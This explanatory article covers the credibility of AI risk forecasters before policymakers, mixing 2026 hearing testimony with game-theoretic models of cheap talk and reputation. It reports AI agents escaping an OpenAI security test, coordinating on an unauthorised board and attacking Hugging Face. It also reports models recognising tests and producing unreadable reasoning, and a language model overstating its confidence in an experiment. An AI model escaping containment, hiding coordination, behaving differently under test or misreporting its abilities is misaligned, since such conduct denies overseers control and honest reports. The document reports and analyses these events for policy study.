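# Reputation and credibility of AI risk forecasters in repeated dealings with policymakers

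## What do AI risk forecasters tell governments, and which of their claims can be checked?

AI risk forecasters are people and organisations that estimate when artificial intelligence will reach given levels of capability and what harm could follow, and that take those estimates to governments. They include small research nonprofits, groups that test AI models, the companies that build the models, and people who have left those companies. Sceptics who expect slower progress or smaller dangers also make forecasts and address the same officials. Officials hear from forecasters repeatedly. Senator Josh Hawley, for example, chaired a hearing on rogue AI agents in September 2026. Two years earlier, *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (Toner, 2024), by a Georgetown University researcher, addressed him as the senior minority member of another Senate subcommittee at a hearing for AI insiders.

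Daniel Kokotajlo was a witness before Hawley on 30 September 2026. He forecast the future of AI at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, until he resigned in 2024, and now leads the AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit best known for the scenario *AI 2027*. The hearing followed an incident in July in which AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from an OpenAI security test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026) also lists as witnesses the heads of two organisations that test AI models, a law professor and an executive from an industrial cybersecurity firm.

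In five minutes of testimony, Kokotajlo (2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*) told senators that AI now writes almost all the code at companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. He gave about a 50% chance that such companies will automate the whole process of AI research by the end of 2028. He warned that putting AI in charge of making AI would be "a recipe for disaster", and asked for far more openness from the industry and for computing power to move away from the race to automate research. These statements differ a great deal in who could show them to be false and how long that would take.

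### Basic terms

Suppose a homeowner who knows nothing about roofs has the same roofer inspect theirs every autumn. One year the roofer says there is a 70% chance of a leak within three years. Economists call this *cheap talk*, a claim that the speaker gives up nothing to make and the listener cannot verify at the time. The three years are the *checking delay*, the time between a claim and the moment when someone can establish whether it is true.

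If the roof stays dry, the warning was a *false alarm*, meaning that the event it warned of did not happen. The roofer may still have judged well, because about three in ten roofs with a 70% chance of leaking will stay dry. To find out, the homeowner would have to look at every roof to which the roofer gave a 70% chance and check whether about 70% of them leaked. This match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies is called *calibration*.

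*Reputation* is what an audience believes about a source's knowledge and honesty, based on past conduct. *Credibility* is the weight an official (here, the homeowner) gives to the source's next claim. A source with a better reputation usually has more credibility, but even an excellent roofer has little credibility on the wiring. If the homeowner replaces the roof on the roofer's advice, nobody will ever learn whether the old one would have leaked, a complication that matters a good deal for AI.

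### Five kinds of claim

Kokotajlo's testimony holds four kinds of claim. Other witnesses and AI researchers supply another, the probability of human extinction.

| Kind of claim | Example | Who could check it, and when | What would count as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact about the present | AI writes almost all the code at leading companies | The companies, today; outsiders with access to their records | Records that show a much lower share |
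| Dated forecast | About a 50% chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028 | Anyone with an agreed definition and enough access, in January 2029 | Poor calibration over many such forecasts |
| Conditional claim about danger | If companies automate AI research, disaster is likely | Nobody, until companies do it | Automation, then a long period without disaster |
| Policy advice | Cut the share of computing power that goes to AI research | Officials, after they adopt it, and only as to its effects | A cut that fails to slow progress |
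| Probability of extinction | More than 10% within a decade | Survivors, after ten years | Almost nothing that anyone could observe |

Claims about the present can be checked soonest, but only by people with access to the evidence. Kokotajlo described the "Swarm" of agents that attacked Hugging Face as about a thousand strong. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had already published a count. More than 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them later joined the attack, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident*. Kokotajlo's figure is therefore closer to the number of agents that used the message board than to the number that joined the attack. The error is small, and outsiders can detect it only because two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research,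 another safety group, had spent six days at OpenAI.

The assessors could check only what they had access to. The METR assessment mainly covered 7 to 13 July, although agents had used such boards since May, and it did not establish when OpenAI learned of the behaviour. Hawley nonetheless wrote to the company that there was evidence it "knew" and let the tests go on. He may be right, but the assessment could not settle it, and a senator's claim about the present needs evidence as much as a forecaster's does. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* reports a broader concern from Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI. They said that no US agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate such an incident, and that as far as they knew, the only people to examine this one did so with OpenAI's consent.

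Even a long inspection can leave the public with little to check. METR later spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, or AI that improves AI) that Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind that 80% from the public version. Legislators therefore have to take most of the claim on trust, even though it is about the present.

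The date in a forecast determines how long people must wait to check it, which is 27 months for Kokotajlo's 50% forecast. The forecast also needs a clear definition of the event. The AI Futures Project uses the milestone of a *superhuman AI researcher*, reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. Other people give similar dates for less clearly defined events. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organisation Apollo Research, told the same hearing that leading companies could develop fully automated AI researchers within two years, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). Because he said "could", his claim would not be proved wrong if no company did so. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has named March 2028 as an internal goal for an automated AI researcher but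 added that the company might fail completely, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră*. A goal stated with that caveat is hardly a forecast.

Even with a date, a number and a definition, one outcome rarely refutes a probability. Suppose a sceptic gives automated AI research only a 10% chance by the end of 2028, and an official starts out trusting the sceptic and Kokotajlo equally. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs, says to multiply the trust in each by the probability that each gave to what in fact happened:

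- If the date passes without automation, the sceptic had given that outcome 90% and Kokotajlo 50%. The official's trust should move to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5), or 64%, for the sceptic.
- If automation arrives in time, the figures are 10% and 50%. Trust should move to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or 83%, for Kokotajlo.

Both results are evidence, but neither shows that anyone was wrong, because a single event can prove a forecaster wrong only if they said 0% or 100%. Forecasters also change their numbers before the date arrives (Kokotajlo moved his expectation towards 2027 that November), so an official who wants to score the forecasts must decide which number to use.

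Conditional claims are harder to check because nobody can test them until the condition holds. Kokotajlo argued that if companies automate AI research, they will run swarms hundreds of times larger than the one in July, and their staff will resemble a board of directors that depends on AI-written explanations. He feared that a repeat of the July incident with more capable systems might go unnoticed until it was too late. According to a wire report in Yeni Asya, *Yapay zekanın risklerine karşı uzmanlardan uyarı*, he also warned of concentrated power, a higher risk of world war, and bioterrorism. If a government heeds the warning and prevents automation, nobody will be able to tell whether the warning averted harm or was unnecessary.

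Kokotajlo also said that good behaviour in a test will soon reveal almost nothing about a model's behaviour elsewhere, because models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. The reasoning is plausible, and the July agents had reasonable-looking scores on alignment tests, which are meant to show whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend. But his reasoning also means that good test results would not be evidence that he is wrong. Officials can now check the steps of his argument, namely whether models recognise tests and whether humans can still read the reasoning that models write out. Asked how far off unreadable reasoning was, Hobbhahn told senators "Minus 12 months", because researchers had already seen it in an OpenAI model the year before.

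Policy advice combines a prediction with a judgement about what matters, and only the prediction can be checked. Kokotajlo cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each spend around half of their computing power on AI research and development, and said that cutting this share to, for example, 10% would significantly slow the race. A government that imposed the cut could measure the result. He also proposed a test of the companies' promises to "pace the frontier", that is, to slow the development of the most advanced models. If they mean it, he said, the trendlines of progress towards automated research will bend downwards. These measurements could not settle whether slower progress is worth the drawbacks.

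In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a lead researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within the next decade at more than 10%, according to CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. Hawley soon repeated the figure in his letter to OpenAI, attributing it to three Anthropic researchers, according to Common Dreams' *Hawley Probe Into AI Breakout Called an Important Step*. Forecasts with similar numbers often describe different events. The physicist Max Tegmark told CBS News that the probability of loss of control in the next few decades is "way above 50%" if the race is completely unrestrained. In 2023 Anthropic's chief executive gave a 10 to 25% chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong", which need not mean extinction (quoted in Prospect's *Can we make AI safe?*, 2023).

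Humanity's survival over the next decade would tell officials little about which forecaster to trust. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk of extinction by 2036 at 10% and another puts it at 1%. If humanity survives, an official who initially thought each equally likely to be right should now give the second a 52% chance of being right. If it doesn't, no officials will be left to revise their judgments. Companies that decline to give a number run no risk of error either. At a New York City Council hearing in October 2026, the council's speaker, Julie Menin, pressed Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta and concluded that none of them could quantify the risk of a cataclysm, according to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own adversary’* (2026).

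### Who makes the claims, and what they stand to gain

Forecasting groups depend mostly on donations. The AI Futures Project says its main funders are the Survival and Flourishing Fund and one major individual donor. In 2025 it received $1.44 million from the fund and $3.05 million from private donors, according to Manifund's *AI Futures Project*. It also publishes its own recommendation to US policymakers, so an alarming forecast strengthens the case for its advice. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* mentions that one member of the founding team came from a venture firm that had invested early in Anthropic, so there was also a financial interest against alarming forecasts at the start.

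Epoch AI, which collects data on trends in AI, also depends on donors. Its *Funders* page lists $22.7 million in general support from the philanthropy Coefficient Giving in October 2026 alone. The Forecasting Research Institute gathers probability estimates from specialists and experienced general forecasters, and it benefits if officials come to rely on such estimates. Groups like these have a reason to keep AI looking important, but they also have a reason to be accurate, since accuracy is most of what they have to offer.

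Evaluators need access to AI companies' models more than they need money. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that by June 2026 it had examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Any of those companies could withdraw that access. METR takes no money from AI companies, but Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that it has acknowledged strong social ties between some of its staff and theirs, and that one co-author of its Anthropic report received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the work. METR's president, Chris Painter, also testified on 30 September and kept closer to the documented evidence than Kokotajlo did. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026) says policymakers need reliable information about "what we have actually observed from AI systems".

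AI companies can gain from both alarm and reassurance. Frightening claims can make their products seem powerful or lead to rules that smaller rivals cannot afford, while reassuring claims help keep regulators away. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, the blogger thezvi responds to the charge that warnings are marketing by pointing out that companies discourage current employees from speaking about extinction, and that the most worried employees tend to resign so they can talk. This is a fair defence of researchers such as Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026 and told the New York council that humanity would more likely than not lose control. Former employees like him have usually given up a salary to issue their warnings, although they also gain an audience. The defence is much weaker for executives who issue warnings while continuing to build AI.

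Sceptics also have audiences to keep. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of neuroscience at New York University, called *AI 2027* a work of fiction but gave no probability that could be scored. The technology writer Naam made a testable claim in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real work than the leading forecasts imply. Naam's newsletter takes paid subscriptions, and he makes a point of calling the forecasters honest. In its *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, told senators about earlier fears that the Large Hadron Collider would create a black hole and destroy the Earth, but conceded that the absence of catastrophe is no reason to ignore potential risks. The concession matters because the absence of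 a disaster so far is the easiest evidence for sceptics to cite but, as the arithmetic above shows, rather weak evidence.

### Who hears them

Legislators hear most of these claims in short public sessions or private meetings. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* reported that Senator Sanders arranged an hour-long briefing for colleagues in September 2026 with Tegmark, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and METR's Ajeya Cotra. Nate Soares, who has long warned of extinction from AI, described members of Congress dropping in on a meeting that month to ask "How much time do we have?" They wanted a *timeline*, a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability, which they could not check for years.

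Ministries and executive offices have more staff, and may soon have more power to demand evidence. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident* (2026) reports that after the July incident, six members of the House of Representatives proposed mandatory security audits of the most powerful models by auditors accredited by the Commerce Department. Senator Maria Cantwell wants federal agencies and the national laboratories to lead the testing, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It’s Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*.

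A few governments already have specialised testing bodies. The UK AI Security Institute runs its own experiments on advanced models and provides the secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), to which an Apollo Research employee contributed. Whether a claim can be checked therefore depends partly on who hears it. A senator may be unable to verify a statement about what a model can do today, but an institute with access to the model could test it within days.

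### Ignorance and dishonesty

An official who finds that a claim was wrong still has to decide why. If the source didn't know better, it is sensible to give less weight to its claims on that subject, and perhaps to go on trusting it on others. If the source knew better and made the claim to gain an advantage, everything it says becomes suspect, including plain reports of fact that the official can't check.

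The pattern of a source's errors gives officials some help in telling honest ignorance from self-interest, because honest mistakes tend to fall in both directions while self-interest pushes them one way. But a source can come to look dishonest without a failed forecast. In 2023 Altman proposed to the Senate a licensing agency for powerful AI. Two years later, under a new administration, he told senators that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous". *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who guessed that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the mood. Altman may instead have changed his mind, and an official cannot tell which explanation is right.

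When forecasters move a predicted date, they may be responding to new evidence or trying to keep their warning current. A 50% forecast that does not come true is weak evidence about what the forecaster knew or whether they were honest, but a witness who misreports a document that was open to inspection will have trouble claiming ignorance.

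## When does the prospect of future dealings keep an adviser honest?

An official who expects to meet the same forecaster again can punish a lie by ignoring the forecaster next time. Economists have worked out fairly precisely when that threat is strong enough to deter lying. They usually begin with a single meeting, where the official can judge the advice only by the adviser's known motives.

### A single meeting

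Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed an informed adviser who sends a message to a listener, who then makes a decision that affects them both. Kivinen and Kuzmics (2026), in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, set out the standard example, which is easily adapted to AI policy. Suppose the danger of a new AI model is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The official wants the strictness of a rule to equal the danger. The adviser knows the danger and wants a rule 0.1 stricter than the official does, and the official knows this about the adviser.

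If the official believed precise figures, the adviser would add 0.1 to each of them. The official would learn to subtract 0.1, the adviser would add more, and soon the figures would be useless. A vaguer report can stay credible. Suppose the adviser says "low" if the danger is below 0.3 and "high" if it is above. The official then sets the rule at the middle of the reported range, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". If the danger is exactly 0.3, the adviser wants a rule of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from either, so both reports suit the adviser equally well. Below 0.3 the adviser prefers the result of "low", and above it the result of "high", so lying never helps. Economists call this an *equilibrium*, meaning that nobody gains by changing their behaviour while the others keep to theirs.

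The adviser can credibly use finer categories when their aims are closer to the official's. With a gap of 0.05, the adviser can use three categories, and with a gap of 0.01, they can use seven. At 0.25 or more, the official should ignore the adviser. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) fixes incorrect statements in the original proof that such equilibria exist, so the theorem still holds.

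The same arithmetic applies to a sceptic who wants a rule that is laxer by 0.1, but the dividing line moves to 0.7. If the sceptic says "high", the official should set the rule at 0.85, well above the 0.65 that is right when the worried adviser says "high". The official learns more from an admission against the speaker's own interest. An official who knows that a witness wants strict rules should read "50%" as little more than "high", and should treat a company's "safe" with the same suspicion.

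### Building up trust and spending it

Officials are often unsure what an adviser wants. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, modelled an adviser who may share the listener's aims or may be an enemy. The listener can judge the adviser's motives only by conduct. The friendly adviser always tells the truth. The enemy also tells the truth for a while to preserve trust, then lies when a single deception is worth more than the trust it would destroy. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) describe this sequence of building trust, exploiting it and then losing it as typical of such models.

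An adviser's good record is informative only if an enemy would have behaved differently. Suppose an official thinks an adviser is equally likely to be a friend or an enemy, and that an enemy would lie half the time on the questions being asked. One truthful report should raise the official's trust from 50% to 67%, and a second should raise it to 80%. But if the questions are so minor that even an enemy would answer them truthfully, trust should stay at 50% however long the record grows. An AI company that reports small incidents for years has not shown that it would report one that could halt a product launch. Similarly, a forecaster's accuracy about next year's test scores does not show that they would be candid about evidence that undermined their main warning.

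*Political Correctness* (Morris 2001) gives a formula for how far an adviser's message should move an official who may not fully trust the adviser. Suppose the official thinks danger and safety equally likely, and the adviser's private information is right 80% of the time. The adviser is either unbiased or someone who always warns. If the official gives a 50% chance that the adviser is unbiased, a warning raises the official's estimate of danger from 50% to 60%. If the official gives a 90% chance, a warning raises it to about 75%. A reassurance lowers the estimate to 20% at any level of trust, because in this model only an unbiased adviser would give one. If the official instead suspects the adviser of always reassuring, a warning raises the estimate to 80% at any level of trust, and the effect of a reassurance depends on trust.

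These figures are for the last meeting, when, as Morris points out, the biased adviser no longer has a reason to protect his reputation and simply warns. In earlier meetings, concern for reputation has what Morris calls a discipline effect, which makes biased advisers behave better, and a sorting effect, which helps the official find out who is biased. The two effects can conflict, because the official can't tell who is biased if concern for reputation makes biased advisers behave exactly like unbiased ones. Morris's main result is that unbiased advisers may also shade their advice to avoid looking biased.

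### How honest mistakes give cover

In Sobel's model, the decision-maker learns the truth after each decision, so a false report reveals the adviser as an enemy. But real advisers sometimes make honest mistakes. In *Using Privileged Information To Manipulate Markets* (1989 working paper, published in a journal in 1992), Benabou and Laroque extended the model to insiders and financial gurus with imperfect private information. They found that an opportunist could manipulate prices repeatedly "without ever being fully found out".

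The threat to reputation can be too weak to deter lying when honest advisers are sometimes wrong too. Suppose honest advisers are right 80% of the time, and an opportunist with equally good information lies in one of every ten reports. The opportunist will be wrong 26% of the time, against 20% for the honest adviser. An official who starts at 50% trust should drop only to 43% after a miss and rise only to 52% after a hit. If honest advisers were never wrong, the first miss would take trust to zero. Benabou and Laroque concluded that where the public cannot easily verify truthfulness, it may be necessary to restrict trading by insiders, which limits what an adviser can gain from a lie.

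In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) proved that honest reporting cannot be an equilibrium in their two-period game between a user and an AI adviser. The adviser reports how confident it is of completing a task, and earns a fee if the user hands the task over. The user is unsure of both the adviser's honesty and its ability. A user who expected honesty would blame bad luck for a failure after a confident report, so an adviser that knew it would probably fail could claim confidence without hurting its reputation.

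A language model then took the agent's place and was given its true chance of success for each task, so any distortion had to come from the incentives. It reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. Human witnesses may well behave better, since they have consciences and colleagues, but the theorem depends on the adviser earning the fee whatever the outcome, not on who the adviser is. A witness who wants a particular law and gets it is in the same position.

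### A condition for honesty

Suppose a false claim would bring an adviser G more now than the truth would. Credibility is worth V to the adviser in each period in which the official listens. With probability q, somebody exposes the falsehood T periods after the claim, and the official never listens again. A benefit one period from now is worth d times the same benefit today, where d, the *discount factor*, is between 0 and 1. At d = 0.9, for example, the later benefit is worth 90% as much.

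An adviser whom somebody exposes loses V in period T and in every period after it. In today's terms the loss is

d^T × V + d^(T+1) × V + d^(T+2) × V + … = d^T × V / (1 − d).

Because exposure happens only with probability q, honesty pays if

G ≤ q × d^T × V / (1 − d).

If G = 3, V = 1 and d = 0.9, a successful lie is worth three periods of credibility. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for AI forecasters.

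| Checking delay (T) | Loss if somebody exposes the lie | Probability of exposure needed for honesty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 period | 9.0 | 0.33 |
| 5 periods | 5.9 | 0.51 |
| 10 periods | 3.5 | 0.86 |
| 20 periods | 1.2 | None is high enough |

Once the delay passes 11 periods, the threat fails even if exposure is certain. If a period is a year, a one-in-three chance of exposure is enough to keep an adviser honest about a claim that company records could contradict by next year. The chance must be about 86% for a claim about 2036, and concern for reputation cannot keep the adviser honest about a claim about 2046.

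Delay is often a smaller problem than the difficulty of detecting dishonesty. Kokotajlo's 50% forecast for automated AI research resolves in a little over two years, and for that delay the table's numbers would require q of about 0.4. But if a forecaster privately believed 20% and said 50%, or a sceptic believed 50% and said 10%, neither outcome in January 2029 would expose them. That would take a leaked message or a bet that contradicted the public number, so q for a dishonest probability may be close to zero however soon the date arrives.

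Advisers can also influence q through the advice itself. Camara (2019, *Avoiding Judgement by Recommending Inaction*) studied how concern for reputation interacts with advice that determines whether anyone can judge the adviser later. In Arghal and colleagues' model, the user learns how good the agent is only by handing over the task, so an agent that expects to fail may understate its confidence to avoid the test. A warning also goes untested when officials heed it, as the roofer's does when the homeowner replaces the roof. A company can avoid judgement in much the same way by persuading officials not to require testing.

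The condition rests on strong assumptions, including that the adviser makes only one false claim, and relaxing them mostly makes honesty harder to sustain. Suppose exposure is certain but takes five years. An adviser who lies once gains 3 and loses 5.9, so honesty is better. But an adviser with an equally tempting opportunity each year could lie five times before the first exposure, gaining 12.3 in present value for the same loss of 5.9. On these numbers, the adviser is better off lying once the delay reaches three years, even though exposure is certain.

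The condition also assumes that honest advisers never lose trust by mistake. If officials punish honest errors, a good reputation is less worth keeping. Suppose an official drops every adviser who turns out to be wrong, and honest advisers are wrong 20% of the time. An adviser who reports the opposite of what the evidence suggests will be wrong 80% of the time, so lying adds 60 percentage points to the chance of dismissal. But because honest advisers also expect to be dismissed soon, future credibility is worth only about 3.6 instead of 10. With a delay of one period, the expected loss from lying is 1.9, less than the gain of 3.

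### When officials move on

The calculations so far assume that the official stays in post forever. Suppose instead that the official stays each period with probability 0.8, and that a successor knows nothing of the adviser's past. The successor will treat a liar and an honest adviser alike, so the adviser loses nothing from the lie after the handover. The adviser should therefore multiply the discount factor of 0.9 by the 0.8 chance that the official is still there, which gives 0.72. With a delay of one period and certain exposure, the loss from lying falls from 9 to 2.6. This is too small to keep the adviser honest, even though it is the case in the table most favourable to honesty.

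An official with a 0.8 probability of staying in office each period lasts five periods on average. For the threat of losing future dealings to keep an adviser honest, that average would have to be at least six periods if the delay is one period, and at least 18 if the delay is five. If a period is one year, few ministers or committee chairs stay in office for the 18 years that the longer delay requires.

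The result depends heavily on the successor not knowing the adviser's record. In *Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost* (Pei 2020), the adviser meets a new listener every period, the most turnover possible, but each listener can see all the adviser's past recommendations and what the truth turned out to be. The adviser's discount factor then stays at 0.9, because the record outlasts the listener. In the example above, with a delay of one period, honesty becomes worthwhile again even if only one successor in six inherits the record. Congressional hearings leave public transcripts, but a new senator needs some reason to look up what a witness said three years earlier.

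Advisers' own beliefs may also lead them to expect the dealings to end. A forecaster who thinks there is a 10% chance each year that AI will cause a catastrophe, or will change government beyond recognition, should use an annual discount factor of 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. The threat of losing future dealings then fails to deter lying if exposure takes three years, even if exposure is certain. The more sincerely someone believes in short timelines, the less a long-term reputation can restrain them, and believing that the next law is the last one that matters also raises G. Such people can still be honest, but their honesty has to come from something else, such as conscience or concern for their colleagues' opinion. The same applies to an executive who expects to build superhuman AI within a few years, and to an official in a final term.

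### When officials forgive

Permanent loss of trust is a severe punishment for the adviser, and it also deprives the policymaker of a source of information. Kivinen and Kuzmics studied this problem with a politician and a senior civil servant in mind, as in the television comedy *Yes Minister*. The politician cannot dismiss the civil servant and has no other expert to ask.

Their simplest model fits an AI company that always wants permission to release its next product. Suppose release would be a mistake in two cases out of three. A regulator who hears no advice refuses every time and is right two-thirds of the time, but one who acts on honest advice is always right. In standard game theory, the regulator can keep the company honest by threatening never to listen again after a single lie, if the company is patient enough. But once the company has lied, both sides would be better off returning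 to honest advice, so a company that foresees this has little reason to fear the threat.

Kivinen and Kuzmics therefore excluded every arrangement in which the two sides would at some point both prefer to switch to another part of the same arrangement. In the best remaining arrangement, the regulator is right almost five times in six. It acts on the company's honest advice three-quarters of the time and grants permission regardless in the other quarter, which rewards the company for telling the truth. After a lie, the regulator keeps listening but refuses more often for a time. This punishment is believable because it leaves the regulator no worse off. They proved more generally that patience never closes the gap between the listener's best achievable result and the ideal, provided that the two sides' interests conflict at least slightly and the listener has a single best decision in each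 situation, different for every situation.

The honesty condition shows how soon an official can forgive a dishonest adviser and still deter dishonesty. With G = 3, V = 1 and d = 0.9, the official must refuse to listen for at least four periods if dishonesty is certain to be exposed after one period, and for at least seven if it is certain to be exposed after five.

Officials are more tempted to forgive an adviser when they cannot go elsewhere. Outside forecasters have rivals, so a committee loses little if it stops inviting one of them. A company that alone knows what its unreleased models can do is much harder to ignore, whatever it has said before. The threat of losing a good reputation is therefore weakest for sources whose claims about the present are hardest for others to check.

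### What patience cannot buy

A very patient adviser might hope to get more than a reputation for honesty would bring. Suppose there is danger in 30% of cases, and an official acts only if danger is at least as likely as not. An adviser who always wants action gets it in 30% of cases by telling the truth. If the adviser could make a binding promise to warn in every dangerous case and in three out of seven safe ones, each warning would have a 50% chance of being right. The official would still act on every warning, so the adviser would get action in 60% of cases. The official would be no better off than with no advice.

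In Pei's model, a reputation cannot replace that binding promise because later officials can see that a particular warning was false, but not whether the adviser meant to lie three times in seven or every time. They therefore have to punish some false warnings that the promise would have allowed, and those punishments cancel out the adviser's gains. If everyone knows how the adviser feels about lying, then however patient the adviser is, they can never average more than the 30% they would get by being honest.

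The answer changes if officials don't know how much an adviser dislikes lying. Suppose they think that some advisers dislike it enough to cancel half the value of getting their way. By Pei's formula, a patient adviser with no scruples can then get officials to act in up to 49% of cases. The figure approaches 60% as the strongest dislike that officials consider possible comes close to cancelling the full value. The unscrupulous adviser behaves like the scrupulous one for a time, exploits the trust, and then rebuilds it. Officials can see that many people who warn about AI, and many engineers at AI companies, sincerely believe what they say. Pei's result suggests that this impression may help the few who are insincere.

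### Campaign costs, audits and fines

Models of lobbying extend the basic repeated game, and they differ mainly in what they assume officials can verify. In Potters and van Winden's 1992 model, the official cannot verify anything but can see that a group has paid to lobby. Suppose a group gains 5 from government action if the danger is real and 2 if it is not, and a serious campaign costs 3. Only a group that knows the danger is real will pay, so the campaign is evidence of the danger. If the campaign costs 1, both kinds of group pay and the official learns nothing. Weinreb and Ricart-Huguet (2014), in *A correction to Potters and van Winden (1992)*, showed that the original analysis had missed a case. When the cost is intermediate and the official already leans towards the group's policy, lobbying may only partly reveal the truth. A large campaign is weak evidence for a company's claim if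 the company can easily afford it.

Groll and Ellis (2016) also assume that officials cannot verify information about policy. In their account, lasting relationships between policymakers and lobbyists act as unwritten contracts that make up for the lack of proof and legal enforcement. They note that the popular press calls such relationships cronyism, but argue that these relationships may sometimes benefit society. This complicates efforts to have officials hear from a wider range of AI experts, because a government that changes advisers often to avoid getting too close to any of them also gives each one less to lose by lying.

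*Competitive lobbying for a legislator's vote* (Austen-Smith and Wright, 1992) makes the most direct use of verification. As Rasmusen (1993) summarises the model, a legislator must decide which of two policies will win re-election, and two opposing lobbyists can each gather information about what voters want. The legislator sees whether they have gathered it and can choose whether to check their claims. A lobbyist caught lying incurs a fixed penalty, which the model assumes rather than derives.

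Optional checks seldom eliminate lying. Suppose acting on a false claim harms a legislator ten times as much as the burden of checking a claim. Checking is then worthwhile only if at least one claim in ten is false. If every lobbyist were honest, the legislator would stop checking, and lobbyists would again gain by lying. The stable outcome is some checking and about one false claim in ten. Halving the burden of checking would halve the share of false claims, which is a good argument for giving officials technical staff of their own.

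A penalty also has an advantage over lost trust because an adviser may still have to pay it after the official has left. In the example with turnover, where honesty failed at a delay of one period, a fine of 0.5, imposed on exposure, would restore it. At a delay of ten periods, the fine would have to be more than 8, because the threat of lost trust would barely deter the adviser, who would also discount a fine so far in the future.

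Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models of verifiable disclosure, in which people can withhold information but cannot lie about it. An AI company is close to that position when it gives a government institute results from tests that the institute can rerun. The company can leave out a bad result, but an official who knows that the test exists can treat the missing result as a bad sign. Officials cannot rerun a forecast of what AI will do in 2030, and they could not fine the forecaster for lying without proving what the forecaster believed when making it.

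## Does wanting to look well informed make forecasts better or worse?

Some forecasters don't want to mislead anyone, but they do want officials to think they are competent or unbiased. This gives them a good reason to work carefully. It also tempts them to say what officials expect a competent or unbiased person to say, which may differ from what they believe.

### A warning that the expert keeps back

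An official asks an expert whether a new AI model is dangerous. Twenty percent of such models are dangerous, and the expert's private evidence, which economists call a *signal*, is right 70% of the time. Out of 100 models, the signal will indicate danger for 14 of the 20 dangerous ones and 24 of the 80 safe ones. So when the signal indicates danger, the chance that the model is dangerous is 14 in 38, or about 37%.

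If the official will remember only whether the headline call came true, the expert should say "no danger" even after a danger signal, because that call will be right 63% of the time. The expert also says "no danger" after a reassuring signal, when the risk is about 10%. The official therefore hears the same answer whether the risk has nearly doubled or halved. If a precaution means a loss of 1 and an unguarded danger means a loss of 4, the official should act whenever the risk is above 25%. Honest advice would reduce the average loss per model from 0.8 to 0.62.

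A more sophisticated official, who uses each call to judge the expert's ability, gets no better advice. Suppose half of all experts are able and get signals that are right 90% of the time, the other half get signals that are right 50% of the time, and experts don't know which kind they are. An official who expects honest reports should put the chance that the expert is able at 64% after a correct call and 17% after a wrong one. An expert with a danger signal can then expect the official's estimate to average 34% if they warn and 47% if they reassure. The general reason, which Wolitzky (2024) gives in *Reputation in Markets*, is that when one answer is much likelier beforehand, able experts give it more often than poor ones do, so the unlikely answer makes an expert look worse.

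In this example, honesty is safe for the expert's reputation only if the prior risk is between 30% and 70%, because within that range the expert's signal always determines which prediction is more likely to be right. Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani tested the idea in a laboratory in *Looking into Crystal Balls* and found that people reported more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain. Yes-or-no advice is therefore poorly suited to rare dangers.

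### Following the first witness

A first witness can influence a second even when danger and safety start out equally likely. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) showed that managers who care about their reputations may copy other managers' investments and ignore their own information. According to the summary in *Learning from Experts* (Valsecchi, 2018), able experts in this model all see the same signal, while poor experts see unrelated noise.

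Suppose the mix of experts is the same as before, but the first witness warns of danger and the second has a signal of safety. The second witness now thinks danger and safety are equally likely. An official who expects honesty would judge the second witness as follows.

| Second witness | Chance of being able if the call is right | If the call is wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the warning | 66% | 33% | 50% |
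| Disagrees | 60% | 7% | 33% |

A witness who testifies second protects their reputation better by repeating the first witness's warning, mainly because a shared mistake harms it much less than a lone one. Two able experts could both be misled by the same evidence, but they would never disagree, so disagreement shows that at least one of them is not able.

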